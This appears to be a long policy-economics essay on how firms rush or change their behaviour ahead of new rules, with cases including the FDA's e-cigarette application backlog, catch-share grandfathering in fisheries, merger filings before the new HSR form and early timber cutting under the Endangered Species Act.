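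A premarket tobacco product application (PMTA) has to include research into the product's health risks, a full list of ingredients and a description of how the firm makes it. The FDA authorises a product only if selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", taking into account both smokers who might switch and young people who might start. The scientific work can cost millions of dollars per product. But a company that filed by September 2020 could generally keep selling for up to a year even if its research was thin, unless the FDA rejected the application sooner in its initial checks.

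The FDA received 269 applications between October 2019 and July 2020, 10,184 in August and 4,567 in the first nine days of September, according to figures that CStore Decisions, a convenience-store trade magazine, took from the agency's website. So 98 per cent of about 15,000 applications arrived in the last 40 days.

### How 15,000 applications covered 6.5 million products

Those applications covered more than 6.5 million products, according to *Perspective* (Zeller, 2021), an update by the then head of the FDA's tobacco centre. The numbers of applications and products are easy to confuse because the FDA requires a separate authorisation for each product, even when one submission covers thousands. Most official statistics count products, as the definitions in the FDA's *Tobacco Product Applications* explain.

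Each combination of flavour, nicotine level and bottle size counts as a separate product, so an e-liquid in five flavours, three nicotine levels and two bottle sizes is 30 products. A hypothetical catalogue of 3,000 flavours in 25 strengths, ten bottle sizes and six mixtures of base liquid would come to 4.5 million, even if the company had only ever bottled a few hundred of them.

One company, JD Nova, filed for about 4.5 million products. After the 2016 rule, the mid-sized Texas manufacturer had given the FDA a product list that included many hypothetical entries, such as strengths and bottle sizes it would never sell. It then applied for everything on the list. This account, in Filter's *Why the FDA Denied 4.5 Million Product Applications From One Vape Company*, comes from Amanda Wheeler, the president of a vaping trade association, who compared the company to a pupil trying to get extra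 credit. JD Nova declined to comment. Filter's publisher has received money from the tobacco company Philip Morris International, so the story is sympathetic to the industry.

Char Owen, who owned a small vaping company and had worked in IT, wrote a program that copied an application across all of a manufacturer's products. She shared it through a Facebook group, and Wheeler estimated that 230 companies used the group's resources. A full application could cost millions, but the program cut the cost of adding another variant of the same liquid to almost zero, which made the e-cigarette form more like the EU chemicals form.

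The FDA checks applications in three stages. At acceptance, staff check that the application concerns a tobacco product, is readable and contains the basic documents. At filing, they check that it has all the required content, including enough information to begin a scientific review. In the third stage, chemists, toxicologists and other specialists assess the evidence. The FDA can reject an application at the first stage with a refuse-to-accept letter or at the second with a refuse-to-file letter, and either letter ends the product's provisional permission.

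On 9 August 2021, eleven months after the deadline, the FDA sent JD Nova a refuse-to-file letter for all roughly 4.5 million products. The applications lacked an adequate environmental assessment, which describes a product's effects from manufacture to disposal. According to Wheeler, JD Nova had written one assessment per flavour, but the FDA wanted one for each variation. About 400 applications with their own assessments stayed in the process. The letter worried the industry, but it removed few products from sale because hardly any of them had existed.

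Checking for a missing document is an odd way to test whether a product is safe, but it was effective here because the copied applications all lacked the same document, so FDA staff could refuse them together.

### The arithmetic of the queue

Reviewing six million products in a year of 250 eight-hour working days would mean getting through 24,000 a day, or 50 a minute. No agency could do a scientific review at that speed, so the one-year period could only work if the FDA disposed of most of the products without such a review.

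Just getting the applications into the FDA's system took months. In his February 2021 update, Zeller described one submission that covered more than 4 million products and others with as many as 2 million files. Some firms sent the same application both on paper and electronically. Most firms did not use the spreadsheet the FDA had provided, so staff had to enter product details by hand.

By mid-January 2021, four months after the deadline, the FDA had counted 4.8 million products and was still counting, but it had completed the filing check on only about 31,000. At that pace, the filing checks alone would have taken more than 50 years. Zeller wrote that the agency was unlikely to finish by September.

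The FDA decided the order of review by drawing lots among manufacturers rather than products, so a company with 4 million products had no better chance of an early place than a company with four. When a manufacturer had too many products for the reviewers to handle, the agency also drew lots among those products. It set up a separate queue for the best-selling e-cigarettes so that it would review the most widely used products sooner.

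By September 2021 the FDA had acted on around 93 per cent of the applications, covering about 6 million products. The letter to JD Nova covered about three quarters of these. Another 946,000 were flavoured products that the FDA rejected in 132 denial orders, mostly because the companies had no strong studies showing that the flavours helped adult smokers enough to outweigh the risk to young people. The remaining 7 per cent still came to roughly 450,000 products.

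The time to clear such a backlog depends on new arrivals as well as on the number of decisions:

time to clear = backlog ÷ (decisions per day − new applications per day)

An office that has 450,000 products waiting and decides 1,000 a day would finish in 450 days if no new ones arrived. It would need 1,500 days if 700 arrived each day, and it would never finish if 1,000 did. In the year after the deadline, the FDA received applications for more than 1 million further products, or about 2,700 a day.

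The FDA received over 25 million applications in 2020 and 2021, counted by product, compared with just over 1,000 in the previous two years, according to *Tobacco Products*, an audit published on 30 September 2026 by GAO, the US Congress's watchdog. If the FDA counted in the same way, some 17 million of these must have arrived in the last four months of 2021, after both the deadline and the one-year period, so they were not part of a rush before a deadline in the usual sense. Firms may have filed them because the FDA had named products with no pending application among its highest priorities for enforcement. It had also sent warning letters to firms that together had listed more than 17 million products without applying, including one firm with more than 15 million. Applying would have taken such a firm's products out of that group, although Zeller also stressed that every unauthorised product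 remained illegal.

### What is left of the backlog

The FDA has now dealt with nearly all of these applications. GAO found that almost 132,000 were still without a completed review at the end of 2025, about half a per cent of those received since 2018. Koplow (2026), in *CTP Acting Director Statement*, reported that the FDA had cut its backlog by about 70 per cent during 2025 and that new applications no longer had to queue for the acceptance check. Helix Innovations claims in its lawsuit that the backlog is still in the millions, but GAO is an auditor with no stake in the case, and its figure is more recent than most.

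The remaining applications have waited 1,266 days on average, according to Tobacco Reporter's *GAO Finds FDA Holding 130K Tobacco Applications to End 2025* (2026). Completed reviews took 507 days on average, but that figure probably understates how long the process takes for a serious applicant, because one letter refusing millions of products counts as millions of completed reviews.

The law gives the FDA 180 days from receipt of an application to decide on it. Under a 2021 rule, the agency starts counting only once it has everything it needs for the review. Helix Innovations argues that this is unlawful, and says that some of its applications have been pending for more than 2,270 days and that one batch took 321 days just to pass the acceptance check. GAO could not tell how often the FDA meets the limit in the scientific stage, because the agency's data system does not record the necessary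 steps. The health department's inspector general, OIG, had earlier recommended a plan to clear the backlog and meet the limit.

By July 2026 the FDA had authorised only 45 e-cigarettes and 26 nicotine pouches, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

The FDA had earlier received about 3,600 reports in 2011, when it began regulating cigarettes and smokeless tobacco, from firms that claimed their products were equivalent to older ones, and it could not review those in 180 days either. The Helix complaint cites this to argue that the FDA should have expected trouble. The complaint comes from a party to the dispute, but the comparison seems fair, because the FDA had already struggled with thousands of filings when it set up a system that attracted millions.

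### When provisional permission does not end

The court's one-year period ended on 9 September 2021. From then on, every e-cigarette without authorisation was on the market illegally, whatever the state of its application. The FDA still appeared to give low priority to enforcement against older products with a pending application, according to Regulatory Oversight's *New FDA Guidance Clarifies Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2026). Zeller had said that the agency could not act against every illegal product. The permission therefore continued informally for years after its fixed end date, and anyone selling in the meantime again profited from a slow review.

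Companies with newer products saw others benefit from this. In 2025 Helix and R.J. Reynolds Vapor announced they would start selling products whose applications were still pending. The FDA wrote to both companies and told Reynolds that such sales would be illegal.

In May 2026 the FDA issued a new written policy on which unauthorised products it would generally leave alone. To qualify, a product needs an application that was submitted on or after 4 November 2021 and has passed both the acceptance and filing checks. Flavoured e-cigarettes also need enough data for the FDA to judge their effect on public health. According to National Law Review's *FDA's New ENDS and Nicotine Pouch Enforcement Guidance* (2026), an application from September 2020 does not appear to qualify by itself, even if it is still pending. The policy removes much of the reason to file a careless application, because such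 an application no longer helps keep a product on sale. However, a good enough application for a harmful product can still allow years of sales if the scientific review is slow.

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids sued over the new policy in July 2026, arguing that the FDA had again let products be sold indefinitely without authorisation. The manufacturers filed their complaint in September. Later that month the FDA announced that it was reconsidering its whole approach to approving nicotine products, according to Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026).

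Congress tried a stricter design in 2022 for synthetic nicotine, which is made without tobacco and which many manufacturers had claimed was outside the FDA's control. The law took effect on 14 April. A product already on sale could stay until 14 May, or until 13 July if the company applied by 14 May. After that it was illegal without authorisation, even if the FDA had not decided. An application therefore allowed at most 60 extra days of lawful sales, however long the FDA's queue was. But a firm with a good product also had to stop selling it in July if the FDA had not reached its application. The law also still needed enforcement, because a seller that expected none could ignore the July deadline as easily as others had ignored the one in September 2021.

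### Virtual currency in New York and cannabis in California

Provisional permission sometimes attracts few applications. New York's licence for virtual-currency businesses, usually called the BitLicense, took effect on 24 June 2015. Businesses already operating in the state had 45 days to apply, and those that did counted as compliant until the state's financial regulator told them it had refused their application. Although this provisional status had no end date, the regulator received only 22 applications in the first round.

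Applying was burdensome because companies had to pay a $5,000 fee and submit fingerprints, financial statements and detailed policies against money laundering and hacking. They also had no reason to file more than one application, since a single licence covered a company however many customers or currencies it had. Some exchanges, including Kraken, chose to leave New York. Waiting did little harm to those that stayed. Coinbase got its licence only in January 2017, about 17 months after the deadline, but could serve New Yorkers throughout.

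California began licensing its cannabis industry on 1 January 2018, when sales for recreational use became legal. The requirements for a full licence included an environmental review, which could take many months. The state therefore offered free temporary licences that lasted 120 days and could be extended. Applicants needed approval from their city or county. This kept out people with no real site or business, but it also made a grower's chances depend on how quickly local officials worked.

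The state could not issue temporary licences after the end of 2018. Thousands of businesses were still waiting for full licences, so lawmakers created a provisional licence that lasted a year. At first, only businesses that held or had held a temporary licence could get a provisional one, which gave others a reason to obtain a temporary licence before 2019. Lawmakers extended the provisional scheme more than once. In 2021 most of the state's cannabis licences were still provisional, and the last provisional licences for most businesses did not expire until 1 January 2026.

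## Expanding an activity to earn a larger share later

When a government divides capped permits according to past activity, as in the chip example, a firm that wants a larger share has to catch more fish, pump more water or run more machines, even if the extra activity loses money. JD Nova, by contrast, could apply for millions of e-cigarette products without making most of them.

Much of the research on expanding an activity to earn a larger share later concerns fisheries. Many governments cap the year's total catch and give each fisher or boat a fixed percentage of it, called a catch share. Owners can usually sell or lease these shares, which are then known as individual transferable quotas.

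### How often fisheries reward past catch

*How Have Catch Shares Been Allocated?* (Lynham, 2012) presents a database of 158 large fisheries that had adopted such quotas by 2004. In 54 per cent of them, the authorities divided all or nearly all of the catch according to historical records. Another 37 per cent combined several methods, 6 per cent used equal shares and 3 per cent used auctions. Counting the combined methods, 91 per cent gave past catch some weight. The journal version (Lynham, 2014) repeats this figure, but a table in the working paper lists 154 fisheries that gave past catch some weight, which would be 97 per cent. On either figure, a fisher who expects quotas can reasonably expect past catch to count.

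One reason is that free shares help persuade existing fishers to accept a cap. Auctions have been harder to sustain, and Estonia and Russia both abandoned theirs after a few years. None of the 11 fisheries that used equal shares later revised the allocation, usually because their boats had similar catches to begin with. That result would be harder to repeat in a more varied industry.

Fishers can increase their share by catching more only if the years used to calculate it are not yet over. New Zealand launched its quota system in October 1986 and let fishers choose their best two years from 1982 to 1984. In British Columbia's groundfish fishery, the 1997 quotas depended partly on catches from 1986 to 1989, which annoyed owners who had entered the fishery since then. Iceland also used past years for the first quotas in its main bottom-fish fishery, in 1984. But from 1985 to 1987, boat owners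 could choose limits on fishing effort instead of a quota, and then earn a larger share by landing a lot of fish. Lynham does not report how many boats earned a larger share this way.

### The value of one more unit

Costello and Grainger (2022), in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, worked out how far a firm should expand. Let e₀ be the firm's activity before the rule, such as tonnes of fish caught, and π(e₀) its profit from that activity. Profit rises with activity until an extra tonne costs more to catch than it sells for, and then falls. A firm that expects no rule stops where one more unit adds nothing to profit. This is written π′(e₀) = 0, where π′ is the change in profit from one more unit.

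Now suppose that a rule may arrive in the next period. Three more symbols are needed:

- ω is the probability that the rule arrives.
- δ is the discount factor, the value today of €1 received in the next period. If δ is 0.9, that euro is worth 90 cents now.
- A(e₀) is the money value of the free permits the firm will get if the rule arrives, given its past activity. A′(e₀) is the value of the extra permits that one more unit earns.

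The firm chooses e₀ to make the following sum as large as possible:

π(e₀) + δωA(e₀) + later profits that do not depend on e₀

The later profits don't depend on e₀ because firms can trade permits. Once the rule is in force, every unit of activity costs the firm the market price of a permit, whether it buys one or uses one it could have sold. Free permits make the firm richer without changing how much activity it then chooses. The model also assumes that each firm is too small to affect the permit price or the condition of the resource.

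At the best choice of e₀, a small change in activity no longer changes the sum, so π′(e₀) + δωA′(e₀) = 0. Rearranged, this is Costello and Grainger's condition:

π′(e₀) = −δωA′(e₀)

If past activity earns permits, the right-hand side is negative, so the firm expands beyond its most profitable level. It stops when the loss on the last unit equals the expected present value of the permits that unit earns.

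For example, let π = 100e − e²/2, in euros, so that π′ = 100 − e. If the firm expects no rule, it chooses 100 units and makes €5,000. If δ = 0.9, ω = 0.5 and A′ = 20, one more unit earns permits with an expected present value of 0.9 × 0.5 × 20 = €9. The firm therefore sets 100 − e = −9 and expands to 109 units before any rule exists. This lowers its current profit by €40.50, but the nine extra units earn permits with an expected present value of €81. If the rule never arrives, the firm loses the €40.50 and receives no permits.

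| Expectation | ω | A′ | Activity before the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | – | 100 |
| Rule unlikely | 0.1 | €20 | 101.8 |
| Rule as likely as not | 0.5 | €20 | 109 |
| Rule certain | 1 | €20 | 118 |
| Permits twice as valuable | 0.5 | €40 | 118 |
| Auction or equal shares | 0.5 | €0 | 100 |
| Past activity reduces the share | 0.5 | −€20 | 91 |

Doubling the probability has the same effect as doubling the value of the permits. An official who wants to avoid a rush could therefore reduce the reward for past activity instead of trying to keep the plan secret.

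How far a firm expands also depends on how quickly the loss on each extra unit grows. In the example, each unit beyond 100 loses €1 more than the one before. A firm with spare boats in the harbour might lose only 10 cents more on each further unit, as with π = 10e − e²/20. This firm would also choose 100 units if it expected no rule, but for the same €9 reward it would expand to 190. So the rush should be largest where firms have idle equipment.

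### Why trading does not solve the problem

Costello and Grainger argue that the rule for allocating permits can change what firms do while they wait for trading to begin. Economists have often treated the first allocation as a question of fairness, with little effect on efficiency. This view goes back to Ronald Coase's 1960 article on social cost. If trading is cheap, permits end up with the firms that value them most, whoever receives them first. Costello and Grainger accept this for the period after trading begins.

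As with the chip owners, much of this effort cancels out if every firm expands. Suppose there are 100 firms like the one above and 4,000 permits worth €50 each. At 100 units of activity per firm, each unit earns 0.4 of a permit, or €20. As all the firms expand, each unit earns a little less, so they settle at about 108 units instead of 109. Each firm gives up about €34 of profit and still gets 40 permits, but a firm that stayed at 100 while the others expanded would get only 37.

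The extra activity may also do damage. Governments normally cap fishing or pollution because there is already too much of it, and expecting a cap leads people to fish or pollute more.

### A simulated market on the high seas

To see how large the effect could be, Costello and Grainger simulated a market for fishing rights on the high seas, the waters more than 200 nautical miles from any coast. No country has jurisdiction there, and fishing is largely unregulated. They imagined that an international agreement would introduce tradable rights later, perhaps in ten years.

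The simulation uses estimates of each vessel's catch, based on Global Fishing Watch satellite tracking of where 4,898 large vessels fished in 2018. The ships' transponders cover an estimated 90 per cent or more of high-seas fishing. The simulation treats each vessel as a separate firm and infers its productivity from its catch, assuming that its owner was maximising profit in 2018 without expecting any market. It sets the price of fish at $1,500 a tonne, the stock of fish at 32 million tonnes and δ at 0.9, and treats the future market as certain (ω = 1). Welfare means fishing profits only, so it leaves out consumers and the wider value of marine life.

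| What owners expect | Fish stock (million tonnes) | Yearly catch (million tonnes) | Yearly profit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No market, or an auction | 32 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Shares based on past catch | 18 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Reverse-grandfathering | 38 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Market already in force (benchmark) | 51 | 4.6 | 4.8 |

Owners who expect an auction gain nothing from past catch, so they fish as if no market were coming. Under grandfathering, with a reward of $500 for each tonne of past catch (worth $450 today), the fleet takes about 19 per cent of the stock each year instead of 15 per cent. The stock shrinks until the fleet catches less than before, despite fishing harder. Compared with no regulation, the stock is 45 per cent smaller and profits are 50 per cent lower.

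The damage also continues after the market begins. In a longer version of the simulation, owners anticipate the market for 20 years before it starts. If they expect grandfathering, the market opens with a badly depleted stock, which takes years just to return to its unregulated level.

This was a simulation, and nobody has observed such a rush on the high seas. The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumption that owners are certain the market will come. In the model's equations, the stock falls roughly in proportion to the expected reward, so if owners thought the market had an even chance of coming, the stock would fall by about 22 per cent instead of 45. Few owners would consider an international fishing agreement even that likely.

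The model's starting profit of $3.6 billion a year is also doubtful. Costello and Grainger cite an earlier estimate that high-seas fishing brings in about $7.7 billion and costs between $6.2 billion and $8 billion, which implies anything from a loss of about $0.3 billion to a profit of about $1.5 billion. This casts some doubt on the 50 per cent figure as well. Another version of the study, with 4,039 vessels, gave almost the same percentages, but it would share most of these weaknesses.

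### Reverse-grandfathering

Costello and Grainger propose turning the reward around. Under reverse-grandfathering, each firm is entitled to the same fixed amount of free permits, less a deduction for its past activity. The value of a firm's permits is

A(e₀) = F + θe₀

where F is the fixed amount and θ is negative. Ordinary grandfathering has a positive θ, and both an auction and equal shares have a θ of zero.

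In the earlier example, suppose F is €3,000 and the deduction is €20 a unit. The firm cuts its activity from 100 to 91 units and can expect permits worth €1,180. If permits will trade at a price τ, a deduction of τ/(δω) makes firms behave as if they already had to buy them. At a permit price of €30, this deduction is about €67 a unit, and the firm would cut further, to 70 units. The deduction has to exceed the permit price because the firm discounts the future and is not sure the rule will take effect.

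The rule does not restrain firms that refuse the free permits. A larger firm, with a profit of 200e − e²/2, would choose 200 units if it expected no rule. If it cut to 191, the deduction of €20 per unit would total €3,820, more than the fixed €3,000, so it does better to stay at 200 and buy all its permits later. The firms that refuse are the most productive, and they also fish or pollute the most.

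In the simulation, the ideal deduction was $660 a tonne, but all 4,898 vessels refused to participate without a fixed amount to offset it. A fixed amount of $450,000 brought in about 60 per cent of them and raised the stock to 35 million tonnes. The best rule that neither cost nor raised public money, shown in the table above, had a deduction of $300 a tonne and a fixed amount of $809,000. It recovers less than half of the profit lost by not already having a market.

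Such a rule could be hard to adopt. In the simulation, 81 per cent of owners were better off with it than with no regulation, but the other 19 per cent were the most productive. An article from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where Grainger works, warns that larger power plants might try to block a similar rule for carbon. Firms also have to believe the rule is coming well before it exists. In an industry where past catch has nearly always earned a larger share, many owners might keep fishing hard in case the government changed its mind.

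Another difficulty is that a generous fixed amount attracts small firms that would otherwise have stayed out. Costello and Grainger found that this had little effect, since small firms catch few fish, but they considered entry only by the vessels in their data. A grant worth $809,000 would surely attract people who had never fished on the high seas. Many of them would do only enough to qualify, which could cause the more familiar kind of registration rush.

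Both kinds of grandfathering depend on reliable records from before the rule, when firms often had no duty to report anything. Ordinary grandfathering gives a firm a reason to prove or exaggerate its past activity, while reverse-grandfathering gives it a reason to hide that activity, for example by switching off a transponder. Hiding is probably harder to detect than exaggeration, because an inspector can ask for evidence of a claimed catch but may never learn of an unreported one. An owner could also move boats into a new company with no history, unless the authority traced each boat's records.

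### Idle boats in the surf clam fishery

Grainger told his university that he still hoped to measure actual anticipation effects. The economist Sylvia Brandt had already found signs of one in clam fishing off the US mid-Atlantic coast. Her paper *A Tale of Two Clams* (2005) compares the surf clam and the ocean quahog, which boats dredge from the seabed with similar equipment. Both fisheries switched to tradable quotas in 1990. But during the negotiations, from 1985 to 1989, the industry generally expected the change to affect only surf clams, so the quahog fishery can serve as a comparison.

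Surf clam boat owners knew early on that quota shares would be free and would depend on past catch. Regulators had stopped issuing new licences in 1979, but some owners had licensed boats they weren't using. Each boat would get its own share, so these owners had to send their idle boats out to fish if they wanted shares for them.

| Period | Active surf clam boats (median) | Surf clam productivity | Ocean quahog productivity |
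|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–84, before negotiations | 119 | 1.071 | 1.022 |
| 1985–89, during negotiations | 138 | 1.012 | 1.009 |
| 1990–95, under quotas | 56 | 1.102 | 1.046 |

During the negotiations the number of active boats rose by 16 per cent, peaking at 144 in 1986. Because regulators already capped the catch, the owners were using more boats to gather nearly the same number of clams. Surf clam productivity, an index of output relative to all inputs, such as boats and labour, fell by 5.5 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for quahogs. Once owners had received their quotas, they could sell a boat's quota separately from the boat, and more than half of the boats left the fishery.

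Brandt attributes the extra boats to the expected quotas, but some idle boats might have returned anyway, because regulators cut the time each boat could spend harvesting surf clams by 88 per cent between 1983 and 1986. A boat that can work only a few hours is less productive, and an owner who sent out a second boat would get a second allowance of hours. The productivity figures are also noisy. The surf clam index had a standard deviation of 0.18 in 1980–84, three times the later fall. And because some owners could move boats between the two fisheries, events in one could affect the other. The study is good evidence that owners brought idle boats back, but weaker evidence of how many they brought back to earn quota.

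The rush also distorts estimates of how well quotas worked. Comparing 1990–95 with the five years just before gives a productivity gain of 8.9 per cent, but comparing it with 1980–84, before the negotiations, gives only 2.8 per cent, close to the 2.4 per cent for quahogs. Much of the apparent improvement came from retiring boats that owners had brought back during the negotiations. Brandt, in *Evaluating Tradable Property Rights for Natural Resources*, adds that before-and-after comparisons of a whole industry conflate the departure of surplus boats with changes in the efficiency of individual firms.

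Brandt recommends giving quotas to firms instead of boats and setting a look-back date before negotiations begin. Allocating to firms would remove the need to keep every boat working, but firms would still have a reason to catch more, since a larger catch would earn a larger quota.

### The EU carbon market

The European Union announced its carbon market in 2001 and started it in 2005. According to Costello and Grainger, companies received free permits based on their emissions from 2001 to 2004. If so, a power company that burned more coal in 2003 could expect more permits two years later.

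Costello and Grainger say only that this "may have induced firms to emit more". They describe the example as anecdotal and don't estimate the extra emissions, which would be hard to do because emissions also change with the weather, fuel prices and economic growth. Each member state also wrote its own allocation plan, so the years used to set allocations may have differed between countries.

There is better evidence that companies responded to allocation rules once the market was running. Some plants had to produce a minimum amount to qualify for free permits, and Branger and colleagues (2015, summarised in Costello and Grainger) found that firms raised output to reach it. In Britain, companies could appeal against their first allocation. Rode (2021, cited in Costello and Grainger) found that those with financial ties to members of the House of Commons increased their shares on average, without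 emitting more to do so.

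## Acting before the old rules end

Fishers who expect quotas may catch more to earn a bigger share. Other people act early simply because the old rule suits them better than the new one, and they want their merger, harvest or building to count under it. Going early pays when

qS > K

Here S is the saving from the old rule, K is the extra cost of acting sooner, and q is the chance that the new rule will arrive and apply. Suppose a factory plans to replace its boiler next year, but a new permit requirement due before then would add €60,000 to the cost. Buying the boiler a year early costs €20,000, mostly in interest and in the lost last year of the old boiler. If the factory is sure the rule will apply, it buys now and saves a net €40,000. It should still buy now if it thinks the chance is above one in three.

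K usually grows with how far the activity has to move. Bringing forward a purchase planned for the week after the start date costs almost nothing, while bringing forward one planned for three years later ties up money for three years. Most of the activity that moves should therefore come from the first weeks or months after the start date.

### Moved and additional activity

Much of a rush may be activity that would have happened a little later anyway. The rest would not have happened without the deadline. Some people act because the deadline removes the option of deciding later. A landowner may leave a marsh alone for decades while draining it stays legal, then drain it within weeks of hearing that a ban is coming.

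The usual way to distinguish filings that were moved forward from additional ones is to compare the excess before the date with the shortfall after it. Suppose an office that normally receives 100 filings a month receives 180 in the month before a new rule and 40 in the month after. The excess is 80 and the shortfall is 60, so 60 of the 80 filings were moved forward from the following month and 20 were additional.

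The additional part also equals the two-month total minus the normal two-month total, or 220 − 200 = 20. A 10 per cent error in the baseline can therefore create or remove all of it. If the normal level were 110 filings a month instead of 100, the additional part would be 220 − 220 = 0.

The shortfall can also have other causes. If the new rule is so burdensome that ten firms a month give up for good, only 50 of the 60 missing filings were moved earlier, and 30 of the early filings were additional. Firms may also wait to file until their lawyers have learned the new procedure. Later months help distinguish these causes. Monthly filings should return to 100 if they only moved, settle at 90 if the rule deters some firms, and rise above 100 for a time if firms were waiting.

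### Merger filings before a longer form

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait, typically for 30 days, before closing the deal. In October 2024 the FTC approved a much longer notification form. It accepted the old form until 5 pm on Friday 7 February 2025, according to a notice quoted in Manatt's *Dramatic Changes to the FTC and DOJ’s HSR Act Premerger Filing Requirements*. The FTC required the new form from the following Monday, so companies had about four months' notice of the final rule.

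The FTC expected the new form to add an average of 68 hours of work to each filing, according to Mondaq's *A Busy Month for HSR Developments* (2025). Lawyers told Reuters that the extra cost would be $40,000 or more (Godoy, 2025). The two figures are roughly consistent, since $40,000 for 68 hours is about $590 an hour. Lawyers also preferred the old form, which had more than 40 years of guidance behind it, to an untried one.

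For a company whose deal was nearly ready, K was little more than a few late nights of work. But the law generally applied only to deals worth more than $119.5 million, and the $40,000 saving is about 0.03 per cent of that. Nobody would buy a company to save so little, so almost all the early filings were probably ones that companies would otherwise have made later.

In the final week, lawyers at seven firms told Godoy that they were seeing more filings than usual, and one predicted a "mad rush". The agency's figures later supported these accounts, which is useful because lawyers have some interest in making a deadline sound urgent. A&O Shearman's *HSR in transition* compared the FTC's preliminary monthly totals with their ten-year averages and found that filings rose significantly in February 2025, then fell significantly in March, April and May. March had the lowest total since the early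 months of the pandemic, according to ComplexDiscovery's *HSR Filings Fall Sharply in March 2025*. Filings had already been above average in December and January, which could have been the start of the rush or a busy winter for mergers.

The fiscal year from October 2024 to September 2025 includes both the rise and the fall, so its total gives a rough check on how many filings were additional. The FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 2,006 transactions, compared with 2,031 the year before, as one would expect if most of the filings had only changed date. This test is weak because annual totals over the past decade ranged from 1,637 to 3,520, and a hundred additional filings could easily go unnoticed. A&O Shearman also attributes part of the spring dip to companies getting used to the new form, so some of the missing filings may have come later instead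 of earlier.

It is harder to tell whether companies also wanted to avoid scrutiny. The new form asks for more information, including about relationships with competitors, but none of the lawyers Godoy spoke to, who were talking about their own clients, saw the rush as a way to hide anything. The American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly campaign group, wanted regulators to look especially hard at these deals. The share of deals for which the agencies demanded further information fell from 3.0 per cent in fiscal 2024 to 2.1 per cent in 2025, but it had also been 2.1 per cent in 2023, and the administration changed partway through fiscal 2025.

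Some lawyers hoped until the last days that the FTC would suspend the new form, and business groups had sued to block it. This uncertainty was a poor reason to wait, because filing early had little downside.

### Trees cut before the woodpeckers arrive

Landowners often have no fixed deadline, unlike the merger lawyers, who knew the exact hour the old form would expire. Under the US Endangered Species Act, restrictions on land begin when a protected animal settles there and officials find out. Until then, the owner can legally change the land so that the animal will not come. In a 1996 guide for developers, the National Association of Home Builders called this the "scorched earth" technique.

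In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) looked for this behaviour among forest owners in North Carolina. The red-cockaded woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old and can feed in pines that are at least about 30 years old. It may travel up to 15 miles to find a new home or a mate. From 1985, federal guidelines required private owners to protect 60 to 300 acres of forest for each colony of birds. An owner who had to protect 200 acres lost timber worth $30,000 to $200,000 at mid-1990s prices.

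Their model of the owner's choice gives the same inequality as the boiler example. Here q is the chance that woodpeckers settle on the land multiplied by the chance that officials detect them. S is the value of the timber minus what the land could still earn with the birds on it, and K is the cost of cutting the trees before their best age. A later draft, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael 2004), cites an estimate that one colony would cost an owner about $196,000, or $102,000 if the owner could still gather fallen pine needles to sell as mulch. If q is 10 per cent, cutting early pays when K is below $19,600 in the first case and $10,200 in the second.

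The 2003 study used a Forest Service inventory that surveyed the same plots in 1984–85 and 1989–90. The study covered 1,199 privately owned plots within the bird's historical range that had suitable trees. Owners cut 385 of these plots between the two surveys. To estimate the chance that birds would arrive, Lueck and Michael counted the known colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot. They used a probit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to test whether owners were more likely to cut near woodpeckers. The model accounted for the age, species and value of the trees, the quality of the site, and whether a timber company controlled the plot.

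| Age of the pines | Chance of cutting, no colonies within 15 miles | Chance of cutting, 171 colonies within 15 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 27.8% | 33.8% |
| 50 years | 44.1% | 50.9% |
| 70 years | 61.5% | 67.8% |

The 171 colonies are the average for plots in the Sandhills, the part of the state with the most woodpeckers. In a separate estimate, owners in areas with many colonies cut their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger than owners in areas with few. Lueck and Michael doubt that everyone cut slightly early. The average would also fall by three years if a tenth of owners cut at 40 years instead of 70. One landowner, Ben Cone, similarly went from cutting at 80 years to cutting at 40 after the government restricted logging on 1,500 of his 7,200 acres.

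The statistical evidence is reasonable but not overwhelming. The results are significant for colonies within 10 and 15 miles but not within 5. Lueck and Michael suggest that restrictions may already have stopped some owners of the nearest plots from cutting. They also used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find a significant result, and some of the estimates would narrowly miss the usual two-sided standard. The Sandhills are also a single region, so if owners there cut sooner for some other reason, such as demand for building land, it could look like an effect of the birds.

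Lueck and Michael estimate that early cutting removed between 5,090 and 15,144 acres of mature pine, out of 961,000 acres in the southern coastal plain. Under ideal conditions, that forest could have supported 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies, a large number compared with the 84 on private land in the Sandhills in the early 1980s. But Lueck and Michael could not estimate how much forest the law had saved on land where woodpeckers already lived, so the law's overall effect on the birds remains unknown.

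The owners in this case would have cut the trees eventually, so the timber sales mostly just happened earlier. The damage to the woodpeckers is lasting if an owner cuts every 40 years from then on, because the land will never again have the 70-year-old trees that the birds prefer.

### Later evidence on early cutting

Their 2004 draft compares the earlier results with a survey of 530 private owners covering 1993 to 1997, and finds much less early cutting. Simple regressions still linked woodpeckers to younger harvests, but the link disappeared when the analysis accounted for trees that owners had not yet cut. In one comparison, trees were cut about 0.7 years younger in areas with many colonies than in areas with few, compared with 2 years younger in the 1980s data. The survey had less detail about the trees, which may explain some of the difference, but enforcement had also eased. In 1992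 officials drafted guidelines that halved the required acreage, and from 1995 a programme called Safe Harbor let owners in the Sandhills protect their existing birds in return for a promise of no further restrictions. These changes reduced both q and S. Owners who sold pine needles, and so had less to lose, showed no sign of cutting early.

*Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, Zhang's separate study of the same bird, also found that owners near known or suspected habitat were more likely to cut. The Cato Institute's *Anti-Conservation Incentives* cites four studies as "powerful evidence" that the law may harm the species it is meant to protect. Cato is a libertarian think tank that favours property rights, and its claim goes further than the 2003 study, which could not measure the net effect.

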